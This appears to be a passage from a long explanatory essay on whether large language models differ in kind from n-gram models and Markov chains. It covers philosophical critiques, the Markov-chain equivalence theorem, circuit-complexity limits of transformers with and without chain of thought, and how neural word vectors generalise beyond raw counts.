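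Veres also argues that the models had little grasp of what code does. On the same benchmark, the best model passed fewer than 15 per cent of the tests for the introductory problems. In another study he cites, a model predicted a program's output slightly better from sample inputs and outputs alone than from the code alone (10.2 against 8.6 per cent). These results are several years old, and language models have since improved greatly at formal tasks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The name "corpus model" doesn't depend on the old scores, but it fits a table of counts and GPT-3 equally well, because it identifies what they are models of and leaves open how they work.

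Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) state the continuity view most bluntly in *Large language models are not about natural language*. They write that large models are probabilistic models of "flattened" strings of words and that "as such, they are not new", because Markov published a probabilistic analysis of *Eugene Onegin* in 1913. They argue that the human mind instead uses a recursive procedure, one that can apply to its own results, to build hierarchical structures that determine meaning. Children do this with little input, whereas large models need enormous amounts of text.

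Bolhuis and colleagues are right that large language models are of the same mathematical type as Markov's model, and a transformer with a fixed context window even satisfies the formal definition of a Markov chain. However, nearly all their evidence concerns how large models differ from people. Even if they are right about children, large models could differ in kind from both human minds and tables of letter counts.

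One part of their case concerns whether large models are biased toward the structure of human language or fit whatever string statistics they receive. Linguists call a language impossible if its rules depend on word position instead of phrases, as in an invented language that always puts "not" third. The following account of the dispute comes from Bolhuis and colleagues, who are a party to it. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2025 that language models have learning biases in line with linguistic structure, citing a 2024 study by Julie Kallini and colleagues in which models learned English better than impossible variants of it. Jeffrey Bowers replied that the models did worst on randomly shuffled sentences, which have no structure and so aren't a language, and that the differences for structured variants were small or absent. In 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues found that models did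 not distinguish English from English written backwards. If this is right, it counts against a humanlike learning bias, but reversal is a poor test of whether a model has learned grammar. The bigram model of three sentences gives "the cat sat" a probability of 1/3, and a bigram model of the same sentences reversed gives "sat cat the" 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 × 1, which is also 1/3. A perfect predictor of English would also do equally well in both directions, because the chain rule can break up the probability of a text from either end. Equal scores therefore don't show whether a model has learned about phrases.

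### Reasoning and the stochastic core

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to recent systems, concentrating on abduction, which is inference from an effect to a likely cause. If someone asks a chatbot why a car won't start on a cold morning, it may mention a weak battery and thickened oil and then settle on the battery, much as a mechanic would. Floridi and colleagues hold that the model only strings together probable sentences, having been trained on many explanations written by people who did reason. They call the result a stochastic core with an abductive appearance.

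They also defend the second premise for newer models. In their view, successive versions of GPT added nothing extraordinary except scale and broader training data. GPT-5.1 writes hidden intermediate text before it answers, but it produces this text one token at a time, as it does all its output. Training on human preferences or checked answers complicates the claim about scale but doesn't change the form of the output.

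The word "stochastic" suggests a larger role for chance than it has. A co-author of the parrots paper, in a passage quoted by the commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, traced the word to stochastic gradient descent, a training method that uses random samples of the data. Floridi and colleagues point to random starting weights and the random draw of each token. But once training has fixed the parameters, the network's equations give the same probabilities for the same input. Chance then enters only at the draw, and a user can remove it by always taking the most probable token. The dispute is about the computation before the draw, which need not be random.

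Floridi and colleagues base their account of that computation mainly on models' failures. Models that solve a puzzle in a familiar format often fail when someone alters it slightly, which suggests that they learned a template. This is a suitable test, because a template and a general method give different results on altered puzzles, and it supports a conclusion about particular models and tasks. Keller and Eisenmann object to inferring from some failures that models don't reason at all, since cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary among people too. Floridi and colleagues themselves allow that models can recombine known pieces in novel ways and that larger models are better at questions that require combining two facts, but they prefer to call this statistical inference. That term covers both looking up a count and working out an answer in two steps, so applying it to both doesn't establish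 that they are the same.

Floridi and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. Someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to follow that question, given the statistics of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions. Shanahan is more moderate than Floridi and colleagues. He denies that a bare language model knows that Armstrong walked on the Moon, because it cannot check words against the world. But he thinks it might become reasonable to speak of beliefs in a larger system that can consult sources, see or act.

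Shanahan is also more open to the claim that language models reason. Whether a deduction is valid doesn't depend on what its words refer to. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, even if nobody knows what a squirgle is. So a model's deductions could count as reasoning even if the model has no contact with the world. Shanahan doesn't think models merely cut and paste from their training text, and he allows that researchers might find a mechanism inside one that follows the rules of logic. He recommends caution with the word "reasoning" until they do.

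### The redescription fallacy

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) identify what they call the redescription fallacy, the mistake of arguing that a system can't have some ability because its workings can be described in simpler terms, such as statistical calculations or next-token predictions. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of cells that fire.

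According to Millière and Buckner, arguments of this form are valid only with evidence that a system so described is inherently incapable of the ability in question. Some descriptions provide such evidence. A trigram model is limited to the previous two tokens, so it can't use "keys" to choose "are" in the sentence about the cabinet, however much text it has counted. The description "It outputs a probability for each next token" doesn't rule out such abilities, because it is equally true of the trigram model, Chomsky's small grammar with probabilities attached, and GPT-3.

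Keller and Eisenmann use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr that helps to locate the error. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Next-token prediction is the problem a language model solves. Whether the model reasons or uses a grammar is mostly a matter of procedure, and many procedures can solve the same problem.

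The fallacy doesn't affect every version of the continuity argument. Bender and Koller give a reason why learning from form alone should exclude meaning, which is disputable but not a mere redescription. Floridi and colleagues cite experiments. Bolhuis and colleagues come closest to the fallacy. They conclude that a large model "in its current probabilistic form" can never be the real thing, but Chomsky's grammar shows that a probabilistic form is compatible with hierarchical rules.

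Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that the comparison with brains provides no evidence that a language model thinks. People already know that brains think, so a description of firing cells gives them no reason to doubt it. Nobody already knows that GPT-3 thinks. The comparison shows only that a simple description of the parts doesn't rule out thought.

### What a training objective leaves open

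Another argument for the fourth premise is that developers train a base model only to predict the next token, so predicting tokens is all it can have learned. Keller and Eisenmann consider this a misconception about optimisation, because a simple objective can favour complicated means of meeting it. They compare training with evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds.

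Suppose a training text contains 6,000 of the 10,000 possible sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and that each answer is a single token. One model memorises the 6,000 answers, while another learns to add. Both have a loss of zero on the answers in the training text, so the objective does not distinguish between them. The model that adds also has a loss of zero on the other 4,000 sums. If the model that memorised can only spread its probability evenly over the 199 possible answers, its loss is about 7.6 bits on each of those sums.

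The objective therefore allows a model to learn to add but doesn't guarantee that it will. Which solution a network reaches depends on its design, size, training procedure and data. Researchers can find out by testing it on sums it has not seen or by examining its internal workings. Some researchers have found evidence that trained networks represent what a text describes, which is hard to reconcile with an unrestricted fourth premise.

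The comparison with evolution explains how prediction could lead to complicated procedures, such as addition, but not how a model could connect words with things it has never encountered, which was the octopus's difficulty in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. This limit favours Bender and Koller, because animals evolved in contact with food, predators and one another, whereas a base model is trained only on text.

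### Burden of proof and parsimony

Defenders of continuity can concede all this and still say that the other side has the burden of proof. If a simple explanation accounts for what a model does, nobody should accept a more elaborate one without good evidence. Comparative psychologists follow a similar rule, Morgan's Canon, and try to rule out simpler explanations such as reflexes and conditioning before crediting an animal with insight.

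Millière and Buckner suggest an equivalent for language models, based on a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, whose makers had stored a sensible reply to anything a judge might ask. It would converse like an intelligent adult, but most philosophers agree that it wouldn't be intelligent, because it only looks up its replies. Millière and Buckner propose starting from the hypothesis that large models are Blockheads and seeing whether evidence refutes it. They think it does, since models can blend patterns from their training data into new text.

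The starting hypothesis is plausible. Experiments have shown that deep networks can memorise the labels of huge collections of examples even when the labels are random, so there is no rule to learn. A correct answer to an exam question is therefore weak evidence of reasoning if the question and its answer may have been in the training text.

The simplicity of lookup as an operation doesn't make it a simple explanation of everything a model does. GPT-3 has far too few parameters to store a separate entry for every possible context, so in most contexts it must do something other than retrieve a stored answer. It could still have memorised much of its training text, which contained fewer than two tokens per parameter. But a defender of the lookup explanation must then add a method for getting from stored passages to predictions in new contexts, and how simple the explanation is depends on that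 method.

Both sides also bear the burden of proof. If nobody has shown that GPT-3 reasons, the cautious response is to withhold judgement, but the fourth premise is that it does not reason. The claim that GPT-3 reaches its probabilities the way an n-gram model does is also about a mechanism, and it needs evidence that a rule based on counts can reproduce what GPT-3 does.

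## Markov chains, lookup tables and what transformers can compute

GPT-3 is a Markov chain in the exact sense, even though its next token can depend on more than two thousand earlier ones. This is possible because mathematicians can choose what counts as a state. In Markov's study of *Eugene Onegin*, the state was a single letter. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the whole text in the context window. The present state then contains every token the model can use, so the next state depends only on the present one.

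### The equivalence theorem

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens. The states are all sequences of one to K tokens, so their number is

$$T + T^2 + \dots + T^K$$

The model moves from one state to the next by drawing a token and appending it, dropping the oldest token if the window is already full. If one such step connects two states, the probability of moving from the first to the second is the model's probability for the new token. Otherwise, it is zero. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain is equivalent to the model, meaning that it gives every continuation of every prompt the same probability as the model does.

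Their toy case has two tokens (0 and 1) and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. They trained a small transformer on a sequence of 40 digits in which each digit is 1 if the sum of the three before it is odd and 0 if it is even. (The paper prints 0 for both cases, an obvious slip.) The rule produces these transitions between the eight three-token states.

| Present state | Sum | Next digit | Next state |
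|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 | 111 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 | 010 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 110 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 001 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 011 |
| 011 | 2 | 0 | 110 |

The other six states have fewer than three digits. From "10", for example, the model can move to "100" or "101". Each of the 14 states has two possible successors, so only 28 of the 14 × 14 = 196 transition probabilities can be nonzero.

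The table contains four closed loops, and a sequence that follows the rule stays in the loop where it starts. Training text that follows the rule therefore includes at most four of the eight full states. The trained network still gives probabilities for all eight states, and its softmax makes every probability positive, so the network's chain can move from one loop to another.

Zekri and colleagues show that if the model generates text indefinitely, the chain settles into fixed long-run frequencies that don't depend on the prompt. The time this takes depends on the temperature, a setting that divides the scores before the softmax. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. The toy model needed about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and 30 at a temperature of 2, but at 0.2 it had not settled after a million. For GPT-3 the theorem's guarantee has no practical value, because the speed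 it guarantees depends on the probability of the least likely way of replacing one full window with another. That probability is at most about 1 in 10^9628, so the bound becomes informative only after more than 10^9627 windows of text.

### Why no table of counts could fill the chain

GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, so its chain has about 10^9628 states. Zekri and colleagues estimate that about 10^9632 transitions can have nonzero probability, and compare this with the 5 × 10^11 tokens in the training dataset OpenAI assembled. Each position in that text supplies at most one example of a full state. Even if no two examples were alike, the text would cover only about one full state in 10^9616.

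Counting would also work badly for the states that do occur. Almost every 2,048-token passage in the corpus appears only once, so counting would give a probability of 1 to whatever token happened to follow it. A longer corpus wouldn't help, because people could never write enough text to cover a noticeable fraction of the roughly 10^9628 possible states.

Zekri and colleagues compare sample-size guarantees for learning a Markov chain by counting and with a network. Known guarantees for counting require a number of observations that grows with the number of states, and so with T^K, while their bound for a network grows only in proportion to T. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because its bound assumes a perfect fit to the training data and covers only the average error on contexts drawn from the language, not the error for every state. Still, it shows that a network has to learn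 differently from counting. GPT-3 computes each row of the chain when it needs one, using 175 billion parameters that all the rows share, so training on some contexts can change its predictions in others.

The theorem does not depend on any of this, because its proof uses only a finite vocabulary and a limit on how much text can affect the next token. Zekri and colleagues deliberately leave the model's internal structure open. The same proof covers a trigram model, a chess program that reads the moves so far and prints the next one, and a mathematician who sees one page at a time, writes one symbol per page, and remembers nothing between pages. Calling GPT-3 a Markov chain is therefore correct, but any conclusion drawn from that alone would also apply to the mathematician.

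### Identical outputs from different mechanisms

In principle, someone could write every row of GPT-3's chain into a table. A machine that looked up the row for the current context and drew a token from it would produce text with exactly GPT-3's probabilities, without using vectors or attention. The toy case needs only 14 rows. A short program that adds three digits and checks whether the sum is odd would also give nearly the same results as the network on full states, if the network had learned the rule well.

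Blockhead, an imaginary machine, runs on a table of this sort, which holds every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Block used this example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

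Block gives a second example, in which a man named Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves on the other's board. His moves are excellent, but they are not evidence that he can play chess. Block also imagines a computer that prints what a particular person would say by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. This computer might give the same replies as the table of conversations, but it calculates them instead of looking them up.

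One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block takes an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences an hour. That gives 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, which is a fair reply for a claim about the concept of intelligence. But the objection still applies to the claim that GPT-3 itself works from such a table, since GPT-3's chain has far more rows than Block's machine has conversations.

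*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's diagnosis, arguing that his machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, Block has not refuted the view that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. But the two mechanisms would still differ, so producing the same probabilities does not show that two systems reach them in the same way.

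A difference in mechanism becomes visible when the task grows. If the window in the toy case increases from three digits to four, the table needs 16 more rows, but a program that checks whether a sum is odd needs no new rule. Computer scientists compare designs this way, by asking which tasks each can still perform as the input grows without limit.

### What n-gram models can and cannot recognise

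In the parity problem, a string of 0s and 1s is followed by an equals sign, and the correct next token is "odd" if the string contains an odd number of 1s and "even" otherwise. A trigram model predicts from only the last digit and the equals sign, so it gives the same probabilities after "10=" and "00=", although the answers differ. A model with a larger n fails in the same way on longer strings. If one string is a 1 followed by n zeros and another is a 0 followed by n zeros, the last n-1 tokens are the same in both once the equals sign is added. An n-gram model therefore has to give the same probabilities after both, however much text it was trained on.

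A strictly local language is a set of strings that someone can recognise by checking each short piece against a list. An n-gram model that gives zero probability to unlisted pieces can define these sets and no others. This limit applies when n stays fixed as the input grows. If every string is shorter than the window, a table can hold all the answers, but it would need 1,048,576 rows for strings of 20 binary digits alone.

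A machine with two internal states solves parity for strings of any length. It starts in the state "even", changes state when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. Machines with a fixed number of states are called finite-state machines, and a hidden Markov model is a probabilistic version. Chomsky's *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) gives an example to show that such machines can do more than n-gram models. The machine in the example has three states and produces strings such as "abba" and "cbbbc", with any number of b's in the middle, but never "abbc". An n-gram model can't match the last letter to the first once the b's fill its window.

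Chomsky also attacked n-gram models with his sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The sentence is grammatical, but not when its words are reversed, and he thought it fair to assume that no two neighbouring words in either version had ever occurred together. A model based on raw counts would then give both versions a probability of zero. But the zeros result from the sparsity of word counts, and a hidden Markov model with states for parts of speech can give the grammatical version a higher probability.

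### Chomsky's argument from nested dependencies

His main argument applies to every finite-state machine, whatever its probabilities. English contains pairs of words that depend on each other, such as "if" and "then" or "either" and "or". A whole sentence can stand between the two words, and that sentence can contain another pair. In "if either the dog barks or the cat runs, then the man leaves", the inner pair has to be completed before the outer one.

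Nesting in English has the same structure as nested brackets of two types, round and square. After "([(" the only way to close everything is ")])". Three opening brackets can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences, each of which needs a different ending. A machine that was in the same state after two of these sequences would accept the same endings for both, and so would make a mistake. Nesting of depth m therefore requires at least 2^m states, which is 1,024 at depth 10 and more than a million at depth 20. Since Chomsky saw no fixed limit to nesting in English, he concluded that no finite-state machine produces all and only its grammatical sentences.

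The theorem of Zekri and colleagues implies that GPT-3 is also a finite-state machine, so the argument applies to it. The consequence is mild, because the length of GPT-3's window limits how many brackets it can handle long before the number of states does. A window of 2,048 tokens can hold 1,024 opening brackets and their partners, if each bracket is one token. Distinguishing the possible orders of those opening brackets takes 2^1024 states, or about 10^308, and GPT-3's chain has about 10^9628.

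Chomsky considered setting a maximum sentence length. A finite-state grammar could then list every sentence, but he thought it would be "so complex as to be of little use or interest". He preferred a grammar with rules that can apply repeatedly, because it describes even the short sentences more simply. The same reasoning counts against treating the Markov chain as an informative description of GPT-3. The chain is a correct list, but it doesn't show any more compact rule that the network may follow.

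### Transformers that answer in one pass

A transformer that must answer in the next token performs a fixed number of rounds of computation. GPT-3 has 96 layers whether the prompt contains ten tokens or two thousand. It can process all positions within a layer at once, but each layer needs the output of the one before. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why theorists compare such a transformer to an electronic circuit that can grow wider for longer inputs but not deeper.

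The comparison uses a class of problems called TC0. A problem belongs to TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, with the number of gates growing no faster than some fixed power of the length. Each gate either reverses a single input or takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 when all of them, at least one of them, or a majority of them are 1.

Parity is in TC0. A majority gate padded with constant inputs can check whether at least k of the digits are 1, and a circuit for strings of n digits can run this check for every k from 1 to n in parallel. For 1011, the checks for 1, 2 and 3 succeed and the check for 4 fails, so the string has exactly three 1s. A second group of gates tests whether, for any odd k, the check for k succeeds and the check for k + 1 fails, and a final gate combines the results. The circuit's depth does not depend on n. Parallel counting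 can also determine whether brackets of a single type are balanced. The circuit checks that no beginning of the string has more closing than opening brackets and that the totals are equal. With two types, it needs a few more layers to compare each bracket with its partner.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. Their theorem assumes that the whole input fits in the window, that the number of layers is fixed, and that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is roughly the number of digits needed to write down a position in the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a partial converse by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, who showed that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if their vectors may also become longer as the input grows.

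The tasks that probably lie outside TC0 are those in which each step needs the result of the previous one. Suppose someone swaps five cups in a row, two at a time, as in a shell game. A finite-state machine with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can follow any number of swaps. No one knows of a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size that can do the same. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists further examples, including deciding whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another.

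These limits depend on an unproved assumption. The abstract of that paper calls such problems "provably unsolvable" for transformers that answer immediately, but a footnote adds the assumption that certain classes of problems are really larger than TC0. Most theorists expect this to be true, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that mathematicians haven't even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem a computer can solve in a reasonable time. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) faces the same obstacle in the practical problem of working out what a student has mastered when some concepts depend on others, and leaves the general question open.

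The results also change with the assumed precision. If the precision stays fixed as the input grows, a one-pass transformer can solve only problems in a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates. Parity isn't in AC0. Intuitively, a transformer that spreads its attention evenly over a long string has to represent the fraction of 1s, and a fixed number of bits can't distinguish all the possible fractions. Real models use fixed precision, so whether they can compute parity depends on whether the input length is unlimited or bounded. In a window of 2,048 tokens, 11 bits are enough to number the positions.

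Making a transformer larger doesn't remove the limit. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if the length of its vectors and the precision of its numbers both grow as a power of the input length. The extra capacity only provides more room for intermediate values. A larger model may still handle longer inputs than a smaller one before it fails.

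One-pass transformers and finite-state machines can solve some of the same problems, but under the usual assumptions each can also solve problems the other cannot. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) write in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that fixed-depth transformers are less powerful than finite-state machines. That is true for the five cups but not for nested brackets, which no finite-state machine can handle even though they are in TC0.

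### Transformers that write intermediate steps

A model runs through all its layers once for each new token, so a model allowed to write other tokens before its answer can use more than one pass to reach it. The text it has written serves as a record of its progress. Developers now train models to use this method, usually called chain of thought.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine in this way. For parity on 1011, it writes the state before the first digit and after each one, "even, odd, odd, even, odd", and then gives its answer. At each step it finds the next unread digit in the input, and a small network inside the transformer computes the new state from that digit and the previous state, which is the token it has just written.

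Finding the digit is the difficult part. The transformer has to match one position number with another exactly. Merrill and Sabharwal represent a number q by the list (q, 1, −q, −1), rescaled to length 1. The attention score between the representations of q and k is

$$\frac{qk + 1}{\sqrt{(q^2 + 1)(k^2 + 1)}}$$

This equals 1 when q and k are the same and is smaller otherwise. It is 7/√50, or about 0.990, for 3 and 2, and about 0.999999995 for 100 and 101. The proof therefore needs precise numbers and an idealised form of attention that goes entirely to the highest score, because an ordinary softmax would give the two positions almost equal weights unless the model first multiplied the scores by a huge factor.

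The same method works for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a finite set of rules and reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape of unlimited length. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement. It doesn't store the tape itself. To read the current symbol, it adds up the movements so far to get the machine's position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and copies the symbol written then.

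How much this adds depends on how many tokens the model may write.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What some transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n (20 for a million tokens) | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the five cups |
| About n² | Find out whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two places |
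| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in time limited by a fixed power of n |
| No limit | Everything that any computer can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the rows from n to a fixed power of n. They assume a fixed number of layers, precision that grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and intermediate text, the idealised attention, and a slightly generalised form of the rescaling inside each layer. The window has to hold the input and everything the model has written. Earlier theorems about unlimited computation often required more, such as numbers of unlimited precision or, in a 2023 paper by Dale Schuurmans, an external memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved in 2026 that ordinary softmax attention and logarithmic precision are enough if there is no limit on how much the model can write.

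The advantage of about n tokens over none depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 is smaller than certain other classes. Le and colleagues prove, without such an assumption, that more tokens make more problems solvable once the number of tokens is at least n. For example, some problem can be solved with about n^1.01 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have enough extra time, but applying this directly to transformers shows only that n^9 tokens can solve more problems than n. Le and colleagues narrow this gap by adding meaningless symbols to the input. If slightly more tokens never helped, the same would hold for the longer, padded inputs, and repeating the argument would eventually show that n^9 tokens are no better than n, which contradicts the direct result. Their proof still assumes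 logarithmic precision and the idealised attention.

### Architecture, procedure and scale

The next table compares the designs on three tasks, for inputs of any length.

| Design | Parity | Nested brackets of two types | Five cups | What may grow with the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram model | No | No | No | Nothing, since n is fixed |
| Finite-state machine | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing, since the number of states is fixed |
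| Transformer, one pass | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Window, precision and length of the vectors |
| Transformer with about n intermediate tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Window and precision |

Judged by what they can compute, n-gram models and transformers differ in kind, and scale doesn't explain the difference. A trigram model trained on a trillion words fails at parity for the same reason as one trained on three sentences. A small transformer belongs to the same computational class as a large one if neither adds layers for longer inputs. Running a transformer for many passes instead of one changes only how the model is used, not its parameters. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues: intermediate tokens let a transformer of fixed depth solve serial problems that would otherwise require more and more layers.

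Intermediate tokens don't help an n-gram model in the same way, because each token it writes pushes an older one out of its short window. Once it has written n-1 tokens, the window no longer contains any of the input. The procedure works for a transformer because attention can still reach the whole input and every token written since.

### The objection from finite memory

In this comparison, a transformer's window can grow with the input. A critic may reply that real windows have a fixed size, which makes GPT-3 a finite-state machine, so theorems about Turing machines don't apply to it.

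The premise is true, but it applies to every physical computer. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 69 billion bits and therefore a finite number of states, roughly 10^20,000,000,000. It can't match brackets of unlimited depth either. Programmers still find it more useful to think of it as a Turing machine, because most of its programs would work unchanged if someone installed more memory.

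The comparison also shows how small GPT-3's working memory is. Identifying one of 50,000 tokens takes about 15.6 bits, so a full window of 2,048 tokens holds about 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention current systems with windows of 256,000 tokens, which would hold about half a megabyte with the same vocabulary. A computation that needs more memory than the window holds can't run inside it, even if the theorems show that it could run in a longer one.

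Block considered a similar objection to his own machine. It can converse only for as long as its recorded strings last, whereas people could presumably continue indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never tired or died. He accepted that his machine lacks this capacity, but pointed out that the idealisation depends on a claim about mechanism, namely that people produce language in a way that would keep working with more memory. Engineers can make that claim about a laptop because they designed its processor separately from its memory. In Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions, the parameters serve as the processor and the text as the memory, so the idealisation is reasonable there too.

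A trained model's parameters are not guaranteed to work on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Small errors also accumulate. If a model has a 99.9 per cent chance of carrying out each step of a parity calculation correctly, and errors at different steps are independent, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. The transformers in the proofs, whose parameters mathematicians chose by hand, make no such errors. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not produce the abilities they prove possible, although the limits they prove apply to anything a transformer could learn.

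## Counting word sequences and generalising beyond them

Theorems about what a design can compute do not establish how a trained model treats text that was not in its corpus. Almost every passage longer than a few dozen words is new, so a useful language model has to generalise from the sequences it was trained on. The unsmoothed bigram model, trained on the three sentences "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat", generalises too little and gives "the dog ran" a probability of zero.

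### How shared vectors raise "the dog ran"

N-gram models generalise by "gluing" together short, overlapping pieces of their training text, as Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) put it in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. Backoff and smoothing give unseen word sequences a probability above zero, but they ignore similarities between words. Bengio and colleagues wanted a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" to assign almost as high a probability to "A dog was running in a room".

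To predict the next word, their network joins the vectors of the previous n-1 words end to end into one long vector x and computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

$$y = b + Wx + U \tanh(d + Hx)$$

Here b, d, W, U and H are parameters that the program learns along with the vectors, and tanh maps each number to a value between -1 and 1. A softmax then turns the scores y into probabilities.

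A simplified version with one previous word and only the term Wx shows what happens to "the dog ran". Each possible next token has a short list of weights. Its score is the dot product of those weights with the previous word's vector (multiply the matching numbers and add the results). Suppose earlier training has given "cat" the vector (1, 0) and "dog" the similar vector (0.8, 0.6), and both now stay fixed.

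1. All the weights start at zero, so each of the six tokens in the vocabulary has a probability of 1/6 after any word.
2. The program reads "cat ran". To make "ran" more likely after "cat", it adds a multiple of the vector for "cat" to the weights of "ran" and subtracts a smaller multiple from the weights of the other five tokens. With a step size of 2, the multiples are 2 × 5/6 and 2 × 1/6, so the weights of "ran" become (5/3, 0) and the others (-1/3, 0).
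3. After "cat", "ran" now scores 5/3 and each other token -1/3. The softmax gives "ran" a probability of e²/(e² + 5), or 0.60.
4. After "dog", all the scores are 0.8 times as large, because the first number in its vector is 0.8. The gap between "ran" and the others is 1.6 instead of 2, and "ran" has a probability of 0.50.

The probability of "ran" after "dog" has tripled, although the training text contains nothing about a dog running. If the other factors keep their values from the bigram table (1, 1/3 and 1), the probability of the whole sentence rises from 0.06 to 0.17. The size of the increase depends on the dot product of the two word vectors.

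| Dot product of the vectors for "cat" and "dog" | Probability of "ran" after "dog" |
|---|---|
| 1 (identical vectors) | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0 (unrelated vectors) | 0.17 |

The bottom row corresponds to a table of counts, where a new observation about "cat" changes nothing in the row for "dog".

Similar vectors do not guarantee this benefit. If the program trained only on "cat sat", "cat ran" and "dog sat" until the loss stopped falling, its weights would reproduce the counts, and the probability of "ran" after "dog" would fall back towards zero. If "cat" and "dog" had identical vectors, that probability would settle at 1/3, since "ran" follows one animal in three. "The dog ran" would then have a probability of 1/9, as in the hidden Markov model that put both animals in one state. A real network lies between these extremes. Bengio and colleagues used between 30 and 100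 numbers per word for a vocabulary of about 17,000 and added a penalty for large weights, so the network couldn't easily fit each word separately. Training on other sentences about cats and dogs also keeps the two vectors close.

A full table for five-word sequences from a 17,000-word vocabulary has about 1.4 × 10^21 entries. By the paper's formula, a network with the same window, 60 numbers per word and 60 hidden units needs about 6 million parameters. One more word of context multiplies the size of the table by 17,000 but adds only about a million parameters to the network.

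In "The cat is walking in the bedroom", six of the seven words have a close substitute (the/a, cat/dog, is/was, walking/running, the/a again, bedroom/room), so training on this one sentence raises the probability of 63 others. Some of this generalisation will be wrong. For example, training on "the cat meowed" also makes "the dog meowed" more likely, until the network is trained on other text that distinguishes the two animals. Bengio and colleagues got better results when they averaged their network's predictions with those of a trigram model, which suggests that exact counts still held information the network had lost by generalising.

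### Chomsky's sentence and sixteen classes of words

Bengio and colleagues call their way of generalising fundamentally different from that of earlier n-gram models. They also acknowledge earlier models that grouped words into classes, one of which met a famous challenge without a neural network.

Chomsky's challenge, restated in 1957, was that any statistical model would reject "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal "on identical grounds". *Probabilistic Syntax* (Manning, 2003) and *Formal grammar and information theory* (Pereira, 2000) both object that a model need not give unseen events a probability of zero. Pereira points out that a smoothing method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good was already in print in 1953.

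Smoothing alone doesn't fully answer Chomsky, however. If none of the word pairs has occurred in the training data, an add-one bigram model gives the two sentences nearly the same probability. The small difference comes from how common "colorless" and "furiously" are, so Chomsky would still be right that the model can't distinguish the sentences.

Pereira's model can. It predicts a word y from the previous word x by way of a hidden class c:

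$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid c)$$

The previous word makes some classes more likely than others, and each class has its own probabilities for the next word. Pereira used 16 classes and trained the model on newspaper text by expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating the classes from the current probabilities and re-estimating the probabilities from those classes. He did not give the program grammatical categories such as noun or adjective. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, such a model learns about 320,000 probabilities, whereas a full bigram table has 100 million.

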